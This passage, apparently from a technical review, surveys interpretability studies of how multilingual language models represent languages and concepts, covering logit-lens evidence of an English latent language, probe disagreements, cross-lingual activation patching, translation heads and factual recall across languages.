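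If the features are interchangeable across languages, the model should still answer a French prompt correctly when their values are replaced with those from the English translation. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They used five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and kept only the problems each model solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 per model.

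They let each model write out its solution in every language. Then they took two solutions to the same problem and compared positions at equal distances from the end. Wherever a feature was active in both, they replaced its value in one solution with its value in the other. To measure the disruption, they used the KL divergence, which is larger the more the swap changes the probabilities of the next token after the reasoning. They averaged this over the swaps, subtracted the same-language result and divided by the average number of shared features:

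$$\text{disruption per feature} = \frac{\overline{KL}_{\text{cross}} - \overline{KL}_{\text{same}}}{\overline{|S|}}$$

Here S is the set of features active in both solutions. The table gives the range over layers in four of the models. At each position, 128 features were active.

| Model | Active features shared | Disruption per feature (× 1,000) | Swaps that changed the top next token |
|---|---|---|---|
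| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 8–46 | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 5–17 | 13–38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 4–18 | 9–18% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 9–26 | 18–63% |

Gemma had about 20 times as many shared features as Llama, but swapping each one was no less disruptive. In layer 15, 96% of Gemma's features were shared, yet swapping them changed the most likely next token 63% of the time. About 90% of Gemma's features were also shared between solutions to different problems, so the overlap seems to have little to do, for the most part, with the meaning of a particular problem.

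Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second autoencoder for each layer, with an extra objective that made its features more alike for solutions to the same problem. The extra objective increased the similarity between languages almost everywhere but reduced the disruption per feature in only 39 of 78 layers. Disruption per feature fell in all 25 Qwen layers and in none of the 16 Gemma layers. Some of the reductions are doubtful as improvements, because dividing by the number of shared features favors autoencoders that share more of them. In layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B, the disruption per feature fell by over a third, but the share of swaps that changed the top token rose from 26% to 30%.

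These results show that similarity doesn't reliably predict interchangeability. They are weaker evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for different languages. Two solutions in different languages may not be at the same step 50 tokens before the end, so a swap could disrupt the model by inserting information from another part of the argument. It could also change features that indicate the language. The experiment has only one solution per problem and language, so it can't measure how well swaps work between two differently worded English solutions, which would provide a ceiling for comparison.

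The controls suggest that some of the shared content is compatible. In 12 of 14 comparisons, swapping values between languages caused less disruption than inserting values from a different problem, and in 13 of 14 it caused less than shuffling the values among the shared features. The antonym experiment in Haiku gives clearer evidence because the researchers matched the positions and replaced one meaning at a time. Repeating this kind of swap for many words and languages would show how often a feature that is active in two languages can also serve the same function in both.

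## Whether the middle layers work in English

The features that languages share in the middle layers could be language-neutral or effectively English. Haiku's shared "say large" features, which promote the English word directly, are consistent with both possibilities. A model's latent language is the language its middle layers appear to use, regardless of the languages of the prompt and the answer. Most claims about latent languages are based on the logit lens.

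### The logit lens and the "flower" example

A model produces its prediction by comparing the last layer's activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison earlier. If h is the activation after some middle layer and u_t is the output vector for token t, the lens gives t the probability

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{u_t^{\top}h}}{\sum_{t'} e^{u_{t'}^{\top}h}}$$

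after the model's usual rescaling of h. This is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama-2. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" with its translation left blank. The last layer correctly ranked "花" first, but the lens decoded "flower" from several middle layers, although the prompt contained no English.

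They used three tasks: translating a word, repeating a word, and filling the gap in a definition (the cloze task). The Llama-2 models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and about 90% of their training text was English. To compare languages fairly, they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. They also tested German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English translation.

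All three model sizes showed much the same pattern in the translation and cloze tasks. The table shows this pattern for the largest model translating into Chinese. Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is, and it would be 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely. Token energy is explained below.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | More likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
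| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

The detour through English was less clear when the model only had to repeat a word. The probability of Chinese then rose together with that of English, though in the other languages English still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the difference, because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones.

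### An English bias in a concept space

These results suggest that Llama-2 translates the prompt into English, finds the answer and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues prefer a weaker reading, partly because of token energy. This measures how closely an activation lines up with the output vectors, relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(u_t, h)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{t,t'}\cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})}$$

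Here v is the size of the vocabulary. Token energy stays low while English is the most probable language, so most of the activation points in directions that hardly affect the decoded word. Those directions could encode the context or the language of the answer. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that each concept lies closer to its English word than to its Chinese one because so much of the training data was English. In their account, the last layers then turn the concept into a word in the right language.

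On this view, the lens can give an English word even when the activation stands for no language. The lens can only produce vocabulary items, and no item means "the concept of a flower, in no particular language". For an English token and its Chinese translation,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{English})}{P(\text{Chinese})} = (u_{\text{English}} - u_{\text{Chinese}})^{\top}h$$

Suppose h contains only the concept, which adds 8 to the score of "flower" and 6 to the score of "花". The difference of 2 makes "flower" about seven times as likely as "花", so the lens shows an English word with high confidence even though nothing in h marks the answer as English.

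The lens can also miss information about language. Llama-2 outputs Chinese, so something in the model must encode the target language even while the lens shows "flower". Low token energy is compatible with the concept-space reading but doesn't establish it, because it doesn't show what the hidden directions contain. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge knowing little about the structure of this space.

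### The claim that models choose words in English

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the stronger claim that models choose the meaningful words of a sentence in a space centred on English, even in ordinary writing. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed English words before "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not before "du" or "le".

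To test this more widely, the researchers had each of four models generate 720 sentences and applied the lens to every word. GPT-4o judged whether the decoded tokens included an English translation or close synonym. For Mandarin, the tokens did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they rarely appeared for prepositions, articles and conjunctions.

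These percentages probably overstate the role of English. A word counted if one good match appeared among the tokens decoded from many layers, and Schut and colleagues don't report how often a third language would have produced a match. Some of the difference between kinds of word may also come from the scoring, because some words have no single English equivalent. French "du", for example, combines "of" and "the". The results for small words don't conflict with the shared grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found, because the lens shows only vocabulary items and a feature for "plural" has none of its own.

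In their second experiment, Schut and colleagues steered the models towards using a target word. They computed a topic vector by averaging activations over sentences containing the word and subtracting the average for contrasting sentences. They added this vector and a second one for the output language to the model's activations while it wrote. They counted steering as successful if the model used the target word and its text stayed coherent. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked better than those from any other language, including the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language would work equally well if concepts were truly universal.

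This is better evidence than the lens because it shows an effect on what the models write. But English vectors could also work better because they are less noisy estimates of the same concept. In Mixtral, the study's words averaged 1.3 tokens in English and 3.5 in Mandarin, so the Mandarin activations may have varied more with how each word was split. Topic vectors from different languages were also fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8). Comparing vectors computed from two halves of the same language's data would show how much of the remaining difference is noise.

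Both groups find that middle layers lean towards English, and neither shows that a model forms an English sentence and then translates it. They disagree on whether models represent meaning in one space shared by all languages. Schut and colleagues suggest that this may be because the tasks differed, with some prompts having one correct word and others calling for open-ended writing.

### How the latent language depends on training data

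If English dominates the middle layers because it dominated the training text, models trained on other mixes of languages should have other latent languages. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three 13-billion-parameter models on 166 words. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training, mostly on Japanese, and its row in the table gives the language mix for that further training only.

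| Model | English in training | Japanese in training | Decoded from middle layers on Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow | 10% | 90% | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | mainly Japanese |

The latent language also changed with the answer language. When LLM-jp had to produce Chinese, the lens gave Japanese words a higher probability than English ones, but when it had to produce French, English words had the higher probability. Swallow used both Japanese and English as latent languages for French and Chinese answers, usually with a higher probability for English.

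Llama-2's low scores for Japanese could partly reflect its vocabulary, which weakens the comparison with LLM-jp. Zhong and colleagues scored a word of several tokens by multiplying the tokens' probabilities, which tends to lower the score of words split into more pieces. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, compared with nearly 97,000 for LLM-jp, and has no single token for many Japanese characters. Tokenization can't as easily explain why LLM-jp favours different languages for Chinese and French answers. But this difference may only mean that an activation already marked for a Chinese answer lies closer to Japanese tokens, not that the model works in Japanese.

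One of the paper's examples tests factual knowledge instead of word choice, by asking in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, the usual month in the United States, and the correct answer, April, appeared only near the end. The wrong answer appeared in just one layer of Swallow and not at all in LLM-jp. September isn't a translation of April, so a preference for English tokens can't explain this result. The result could still come from English training text about schools, without the model working in English. The paper shows only one such question in detail.

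In another test on Swallow, Zhong and colleagues averaged the change in activation from layer 26 to layer 40 over 30 pairs of English and Japanese words. Adding this average to the activation at layer 26 changed the top decoded tokens from English to Japanese. If the same shift works for many words, the apparent English may be an offset they share, which fits the concept-space reading, although a translation step could have a similar average effect.

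A model trained on a broader mix of languages shows a broader range of them in its intermediate layers. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese, using the lens on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which wasn't part of the task. In most layers, English dominated in Llama-3.1 and Chinese in the adapted model.

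English was still the strongest latent language in Aya. In the English-to-Chinese example, that could come from the prompt, but Trinley and colleagues also report significantly higher activation for English overall. The output language affected what the lens showed more than the input language did, significantly changing the results for 12 of the 13 languages, compared with 7 for the input language.

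Results that don't rely on decoded words also suggest that the dominant language depends on training data. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) measured dominance by the similarity of sentence representations, and found that English was dominant in Llama-2, while several languages, including English and Chinese, were dominant in BLOOM. Harrasse and colleagues found a shared space in a model trained without any English, so English isn't necessary for one. But further training doesn't necessarily replace a model's original latent language. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which adapted models kept developing their predictions in the base model's language until the final layers.

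### What newer models show

Llama-2 dates from 2023, so the original result is now mostly of historical interest as a description of models. Newer open models vary more. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) repeated the translation task with English as neither the source nor the target. The probability of English words was still fairly high in Llama-2-7B, lower in Aya-23-8B and lowest in Apertus-8B. Apertus, the most multilingual of the three by its scores on exam questions, also switched to the target language at an earlier layer.

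Qwen-3, a more recent family from a Chinese developer, still shows a shift to English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the first token of the model's written reasoning. Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models adapted to Japanese. Many tokens decoded from Qwen-3 and Swallow were Chinese, while those from CAT-Thinking were mostly Japanese from the early layers onward. The paper describes the lens results as suggestive evidence, not causal evidence.

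That test measures something different from the "flower" example, because reasoning models often write their reasoning in English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) finds that Qwen-3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B reason almost entirely in English on translated maths problems. If the next word is English, the lens should show English in the last layers whatever the latent language is. Written reasoning is part of a model's output, so its language doesn't establish whether the middle layers work in English.

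### Three probes on the same activations

The logit lens is only one way to assign a language to an activation. Bayazit and colleagues asked whether other probes give the same result. They tested up to 12 models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in up to 27 languages, using three main probes:

- **Raw logit lens.** In ordinary text there is no fixed list of correct words to look up. They therefore generated short continuations from each middle layer and had an automatic classifier identify the language.
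- **Tuned lens.** This first applies a mapping, trained separately for each layer, that predicts the final layer's activation from the current one. The rest works as in the raw lens.
- **Gaussian mixture model (GMM).** This skips the vocabulary. At each layer, the researchers collected activations on text in each language and described each set by its mean μ and its spread Σ. They then computed which language's set a new activation most resembled.

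With equal weight on every language, the GMM gives language ℓ the probability

$$q(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

where 𝒩 is the density of a bell curve in many dimensions.

The main comparison used 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English, and activations from the middle of each prompt. In the later layers, the raw lens gave much more probability to English, while the tuned lens and the GMM favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the GMM was clearest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. In Apertus, both gave English little probability on average.

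The GMM results also differed between models. In this study, a pivot is a case where the most likely language isn't the language of the prompt. Llama-2's pivots were to both English and other languages, Aya-23 had a temporary rise in pivots to English, and nearly all of Apertus's pivots were to languages other than English. OLMo-2 kept a strong signal for a single language through nearly all its layers. The subject of the questions made little difference for a given model and probe.

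### How the estimates change during training

Bayazit and colleagues also followed two models through ten checkpoints, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. OLMo-2 is trained mainly on English. In the table, "dominance" means the probability a probe gives to the language it ranks highest, whichever that is.

| | OLMo-2-7B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | high dominance from the first checkpoint | sharp change between 20% and 40% of training |
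| Logit lens | dominance settles over the first 20–30% of training | sharp change in the same period |
| Agreement on the top language | low throughout | especially low |

In Apertus, dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9 on both probes after the change. Both gave confident results there, but they often indicated different languages. In OLMo-2, the GMM rarely showed a confident pivot away from the prompt's language, while the lens showed one moderately often, and slightly more often as training went on. Most of the changes in both models were in the late layers. The first checkpoint comes about 5% of the way through the training studied, so the high starting value in OLMo-2 doesn't show that languages are separate from the start of training.

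Chat training had much smaller effects. Bayazit and colleagues found little systematic shift, although they had expected chat training to push models towards English because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data.

### What the disagreement means for earlier claims

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the probes measure different aspects of how a model handles languages, so none of them directly reveals a single internal language. Their own lens results reproduce the English bias measured earlier in Llama-2, but they dispute the inference that a model works in English because the lens decodes English.

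Their results also don't show that the GMM is right and the lens wrong. The researchers fitted the GMM to activations on text in each language, so it is good at detecting traces of the prompt's language. A model could keep such traces while working in English, and the GMM would still favour the prompt's language. The tuned lens is biased too, because its training pushes it towards the final prediction. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it could remove any sign that the model passes through English.

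Like the lens, the GMM has no option for "no language". Its probabilities reflect only how well each language fits compared with the others, so one language can get a very high probability even when none fits well. In the version used here, log-probabilities add up over dimensions, so many small differences can make a large one. If an activation fits French better than German by only 0.1 in each of 100 dimensions, the total difference is 10, which makes French about 22,000 times as likely.

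How researchers fit the model may also matter. Bayazit and colleagues treat dimensions as independent within each language and weight all languages equally. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) instead allows dimensions to vary together and weights languages by their number of tokens. It links failures of multilingual interpretability methods to anisotropy, the tendency of activations to concentrate in a few directions.

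There is good evidence that middle-layer activations in English-heavy models are often closer to English words than to words of the output language. This supports Wendler and colleagues' reading better than the idea that models translate into English and back. The stronger claim, that English has a privileged role in choosing meanings, depends mainly on the steering results. Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions, so they didn't test those results, and they acknowledge that without a known right answer they can't say which probe best reflects the computation. Swapping concepts between prompts in different languages gives more direct evidence, because it tests what later layers do with an activation without first assigning that activation to a language.

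## Swapping concepts and recalling facts across languages

Suppose a model is about to translate "lemon" into Chinese, and a researcher replaces some of its activations with ones from a prompt about a book. If the model then writes the Chinese word for "book", its later layers can use the new concept without also switching to the other prompt's language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran experiments like this on Llama 2 7B, one of the models whose middle layers favour English words under the logit lens.

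### Copying activations between two translation prompts

Each prompt contained five words with their translations and a sixth word to translate. In the paper's example, the source prompt's task is to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt's is to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues patched the last token's residual stream from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time, over 200 pairs of prompts. For each layer, they measured the probability of every answer in the table, counting synonyms.

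| Answer | What the patch carried over | Layers where this answer was most likely |
|---|---|---|
| "lemon" in Chinese | neither language nor concept | 0–11 |
| "lemon" in Italian | the output language only | 12–16 |
| "book" in Italian | language and concept | 17–31 |
| "book" in Chinese | the concept only | none |

The output language therefore reaches the last token before the concept does. A patch at layer 14 makes the model write Italian, but the concept still comes from the target prompt because it hasn't reached the last token by that layer. This order applies only to the last token, and the model may have worked out the concept earlier, at the word itself. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5-7B, the peak for "lemon" in Italian was lower, which suggests that language and concept arrive closer together.

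To get the model to produce the Chinese word for "book", Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, and overwrote every layer from a chosen one upwards. The model then gave the Chinese word a high probability, as long as the patch started at layer 15 or earlier.

Two explanations fit these results. The model might have one concept of a book that all languages share, plus a way of expressing it in each language. Or it might have a German version of "book" and a separate mapping for each pair of languages, such as German to Chinese.

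### Averaging a concept over several languages

To decide between the accounts, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over five prompts with different languages and patched in the average. If an activation is the sum of a shared concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ, then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the model shares one concept of "book" across languages, averaging blurs the language but preserves the concept, so the model should still be able to translate it. If the model has only language-specific versions of "book", the average matches none of them, and the probability of the right answer should fall.

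The probability rose, and it also rose in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over five sets of German-to-Italian examples didn't raise it, so smoothing out the effect of particular examples can't explain the increase. Dumas and colleagues suggest that averaging over languages works like a majority vote, since some languages may lead the model to the right concept more reliably than others.

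The main example has a flaw, however. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average included an activation from the Chinese word for "book". The model could have partly copied that word, and the German-to-Italian control doesn't rule this out. The test also can't distinguish a single shared concept from language-specific versions that lie close together, because the average of several nearby points is close to all of them. This difference may not matter much, though, for deciding whether languages can substitute for one another.

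The averages also worked when Dumas and colleagues patched them into a prompt that asked for a definition. Llama 2 wrote definitions about as close to the dictionary's as when the researchers gave it the word directly, or slightly closer. The researchers scored closeness with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning and tested only simple, picturable nouns.

### Shared concepts during training, and some misleading gains

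Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided the problem with Chinese by excluding English and both of the target prompt's languages from the average. They repeated the experiment with 398 nouns on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. They required the whole word to match the expected translation, because a correct first token can lead to a wrong word, as with "organ" and "organizer".

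Even early in training, the model expressed a patched-in concept at least as accurately as it translated the same concept normally for most language pairs. If the model had first formed its concepts in English, activations from a prompt that copies English words should have worked before the averaged activations did. For English answers, the English activations were the best at first, but the averages were nearly as good. For Chinese and Russian answers, the English activations did no better than the averages. So there is little sign of an earlier English-only stage, though one could have ended before the first checkpoint.

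Some of the gains in accuracy don't reflect better translation. French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. EuroLLM normally translated it as "avocado", but with the patch it switched to "attorney", the answer in the dataset. Its translation of Spanish "mañana" likewise changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". The model also tended to copy French "tour" into English unchanged, and the patch made it write "tower". Averaging over languages removes ambiguities that exist in only one of them and reduces copying, so accuracy rises even if the model's knowledge of the words is no better.

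Part of the rise that Dumas and colleagues measured may have the same cause, so the rise isn't evidence that the average is a purer version of the concept. Shared concepts still best explain why the patch works, since the other languages couldn't resolve the ambiguity of "avocat" if the model couldn't combine their activations.

Patching helped most when the answer was in English and least when it was in Russian, which suggests that the model is better at expressing shared concepts in some languages than in others. With French and Spanish input, patching made the translations of the rarest words worse.

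### Heads that translate whole sentences

To translate a sentence, a model must write in the right language and preserve the meaning. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads behind each task, using prompts with five translated sentences. They corrupted the prompts either by giving correct translations in a mixture of languages or by giving unrelated sentences in the right language. Patching clean activations into the mixed-language prompts identified "language heads", and patching them into the prompts with unrelated sentences identified "translation heads".

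In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads of each kind overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.13, compared with about 0.03 by chance, so most heads had only one of the two roles. Mostly the same heads mattered in all 20 translation directions (English to and from ten languages). Lasnier and colleagues also gave the model a sentence with no examples or instruction and added the average outputs of the top 1% of each kind of head. The model translated about as well as it did when given an instruction. Vectors from the translation heads also worked for other language pairs, with Wolof the main exception.

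These vectors are averages over many sentences, so they can't contain the meaning of the sentence being translated. They are function vectors for the task of preserving meaning. Their transfer is evidence that the model sets up translation the same way for many language pairs, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the same concepts across languages.

Disabling 1% of the language heads made Gemma mix several languages in one sentence when it translated out of English. When it translated into English, its translations got worse but stayed in English. This fits the evidence from Haiku that English is the default output.

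*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for attention heads that carry the content of the sentence being translated. It kept a correct translation fixed, swapped the source sentence for an unrelated one, and used gradients to estimate how much each head helped make the translation more likely with the original source than with the replacement. It covered all 56 translation directions among eight languages in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. A few heads ranked in the top 20 in every direction.

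Brinton and colleagues hypothesize that a model converts the source sentence into features it also uses for other tasks, then generates the translation from those features. If so, disabling the translation heads should damage other tasks too. They replaced the outputs of ten translation heads with averages, and translation quality fell by about twice as much as when they did the same to random heads from the same layers. The model's preference for the right answer on multiple-choice knowledge questions also fell further than with random heads. The effect on grammar judgments was smaller.

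This is evidence for shared heads, but the hypothesis is about shared features. The same head can carry different content in two tasks, as one did for the two name orders in GPT-2 small. The replacement averages also came from translation prompts, so they may have added information about translation to the knowledge questions, especially at the heads most involved in translating. Using averages from other knowledge questions would have been a fairer test.

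Two other results support the hypothesis without identifying a mechanism. One score for each source language and one for each target language accounted for 93% of the variation in translation quality in Llama and 88% in Aya, which leaves little variation for mechanisms specific to a language pair to explain. Brinton and colleagues also trained Llama further on ordinary text, mostly in Xhosa, with no paired translations. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 16.8 to 24.8 for Xhosa to English. Training on paired sentences raised it to 24.9. In the smaller TinyAya-3B, ordinary text produced 73% of the gain from paired sentences. The original training data may have included translations, so these results don't show that a model can learn to translate without seeing any.

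### Word order as a separate step

Languages also differ in word order, and *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests whether a model chooses the order separately from the words. It uses the same kind of patching as Dumas and colleagues, but with phrases in which the next word also reveals the order. French puts "car" before "green", while Dutch puts "red" before "chair". The table shows what Llama 3 8B wrote when the patch went from a Dutch prompt for "red chair" into a French prompt for "green car".

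| Next word | Word order | Language | Phrase | Patched layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voiture (car) | French | French | green car | before 14 |
| verte (green) | Dutch | French | green car | from 14 |
| groene (green) | Dutch | Dutch | green car | from 17 |
| rode (red) | Dutch | Dutch | red chair | from 19 |

In eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, word order came first, then language, then content. The evidence for a separate word-order step is weaker than this count makes it look, because patching raised the probability of answers like "verte" by at most 5 to 10 percentage points in Llama and Aya Expanse, and by no more than 2 in mGPT. The mGPT effects are too small to establish an order. Without mGPT, five of the remaining six combinations show this order.

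In Llama, the effect on word order came mainly from head 14.25. Replacing its output with its average output for a language with a different word order shifted the prediction slightly towards that order, without making words from that language more likely. But the head's average outputs for languages with the same word order weren't especially similar. This might be because word order takes up only a few directions in the output, which comparing whole outputs would miss.

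### English before content, other languages later

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used full sentences to trace the order in which language and content emerge in a model. They looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction and poorly in another, for instance well from Hindi to English but poorly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the last token's residual stream, one layer at a time, from the successful run into the failing one. As controls, they used the activation for a different sentence and the average activation over many sentences. If these controls work as well as the matching sentence's activation, the patch isn't transferring that sentence's content.

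| Layer where the effect begins | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content transfers | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Output switches to a closely related language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

At layer 16 in Gemma, patching in an activation from a different sentence switched the output to English just as well as patching in one from the matching sentence. At layer 17, only the matching sentence's activation improved the translation. Content also began to transfer at layer 17 in a reading-comprehension test. On questions that Gemma had mostly got wrong in one language and right in another, patching in the activation for the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With another question's activation, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

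Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first carries a default English signal and settles on a particular other language only later. The English part is well supported, although the successful prompts asked for English, so the patch may have carried that request rather than a default. The later step is less certain because few outputs switched when the patch went between two other languages. At most 12% switched when a patch from a prompt for Swedish went into one for Nynorsk, a form of Norwegian, and at most 8% switched between Ukrainian and Russian.

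The late step also seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, where Italian and Dutch reached the last token before the concept. This may be because Dumas and colleagues measured one word, whereas Qian and Scherrer let the model write a whole sentence after a patch at a single token. At every later word, the model can attend to the Nynorsk examples in the prompt and return to Nynorsk. A switch to English may last longer because English is easy for the model to continue. Across these studies, some information about the output language arrives before the content, but it is unclear whether the exact language is fixed by then.

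Qian and Scherrer also tried to switch outputs to English with sparse autoencoder features. Suppressing features for the old language, activating features for English, or doing both left 0–5% of outputs in English, the same as without any intervention. By contrast, patching in the matching activation, the average activation, or the average difference between successful and failing runs put 76–97% of Gemma's outputs into English, though the paper also gives lower figures for the matching activation at layer 16, down to 39% for one pair of directions.

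The English signal may be spread over many features. At layers 15 and 16, the 50 most relevant features captured only about half of the direction that causes the switch, compared with 80% at layer 13. But the interventions used three to seven hand-checked features per layer, so a larger or better-chosen set might still work. In Haiku, edits to transcoder features did change the output language. Someone comparing prompts through an autoencoder could miss a signal that has a large effect on the output because it hardly appears among the features.

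### Facts that a model recalls in only some languages

Language models often fail to recall in one language a fact they know in another. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) found this in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, which tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages. The failure is unexpected if languages share concepts, because a fact learned in one should then be available in the others.

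Some of the inconsistency between languages may come from rewording the question. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, found that two older models, mBERT and XLM-R, gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases of the same factual query in English, and were even less consistent in 45 other languages. Translating a question also rewords it, so we should expect answers to agree across languages at most as often as they agree across paraphrases within a language.

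A model could answer wrongly in one language because it fails to retrieve the fact, or because it retrieves the fact but fails to express it. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, attribute many errors to the second cause. They find that multilingual models hold knowledge in a language-independent form through most layers and convert it to language-specific forms only in the final ones. Errors in that conversion often produce a wrong answer even when the model answers correctly in other languages. Adding a linear shortcut that bypasses the final layers' computations improved accuracy and agreement between languages. These results are consistent with Harrasse and colleagues' finding that output features are weak for languages other than English.

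According to Dumas and colleagues, parallel work by Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2025), *How do multilingual language models remember facts?*, finds that large parts of the recall process don't depend on the language. The content and the language of the answer again enter at different layers, but content comes first, the reverse of translation, so the order seems to depend on the task. Language may come first in translation because the examples in the prompt establish the output language before the model reaches the new word.

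The reading-comprehension result shows that errors can also arise before the output stage. Gemma had the wrong answer at the last token by layer 17, and patching in the activation from a language where it succeeded usually corrected the answer. But the model didn't need to recall facts, which were in the passage, or translate its answers, which were letters from A to D. Running the same experiment on factual questions with answers in words would help locate the failures that Wang and colleagues describe. If the model still gave the wrong word after receiving a correct activation from another language, the problem would lie in the output stage; otherwise, it would more likely lie in retrieval.

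A model that answers a question correctly in two languages may have stored the fact twice. For example, it could have learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia separately from English and French text. To test this, a researcher could change the stored fact using only English prompts, then ask the question in French. If the French answer changed too, and other French answers didn't, the model would be using the same stored fact in both languages.
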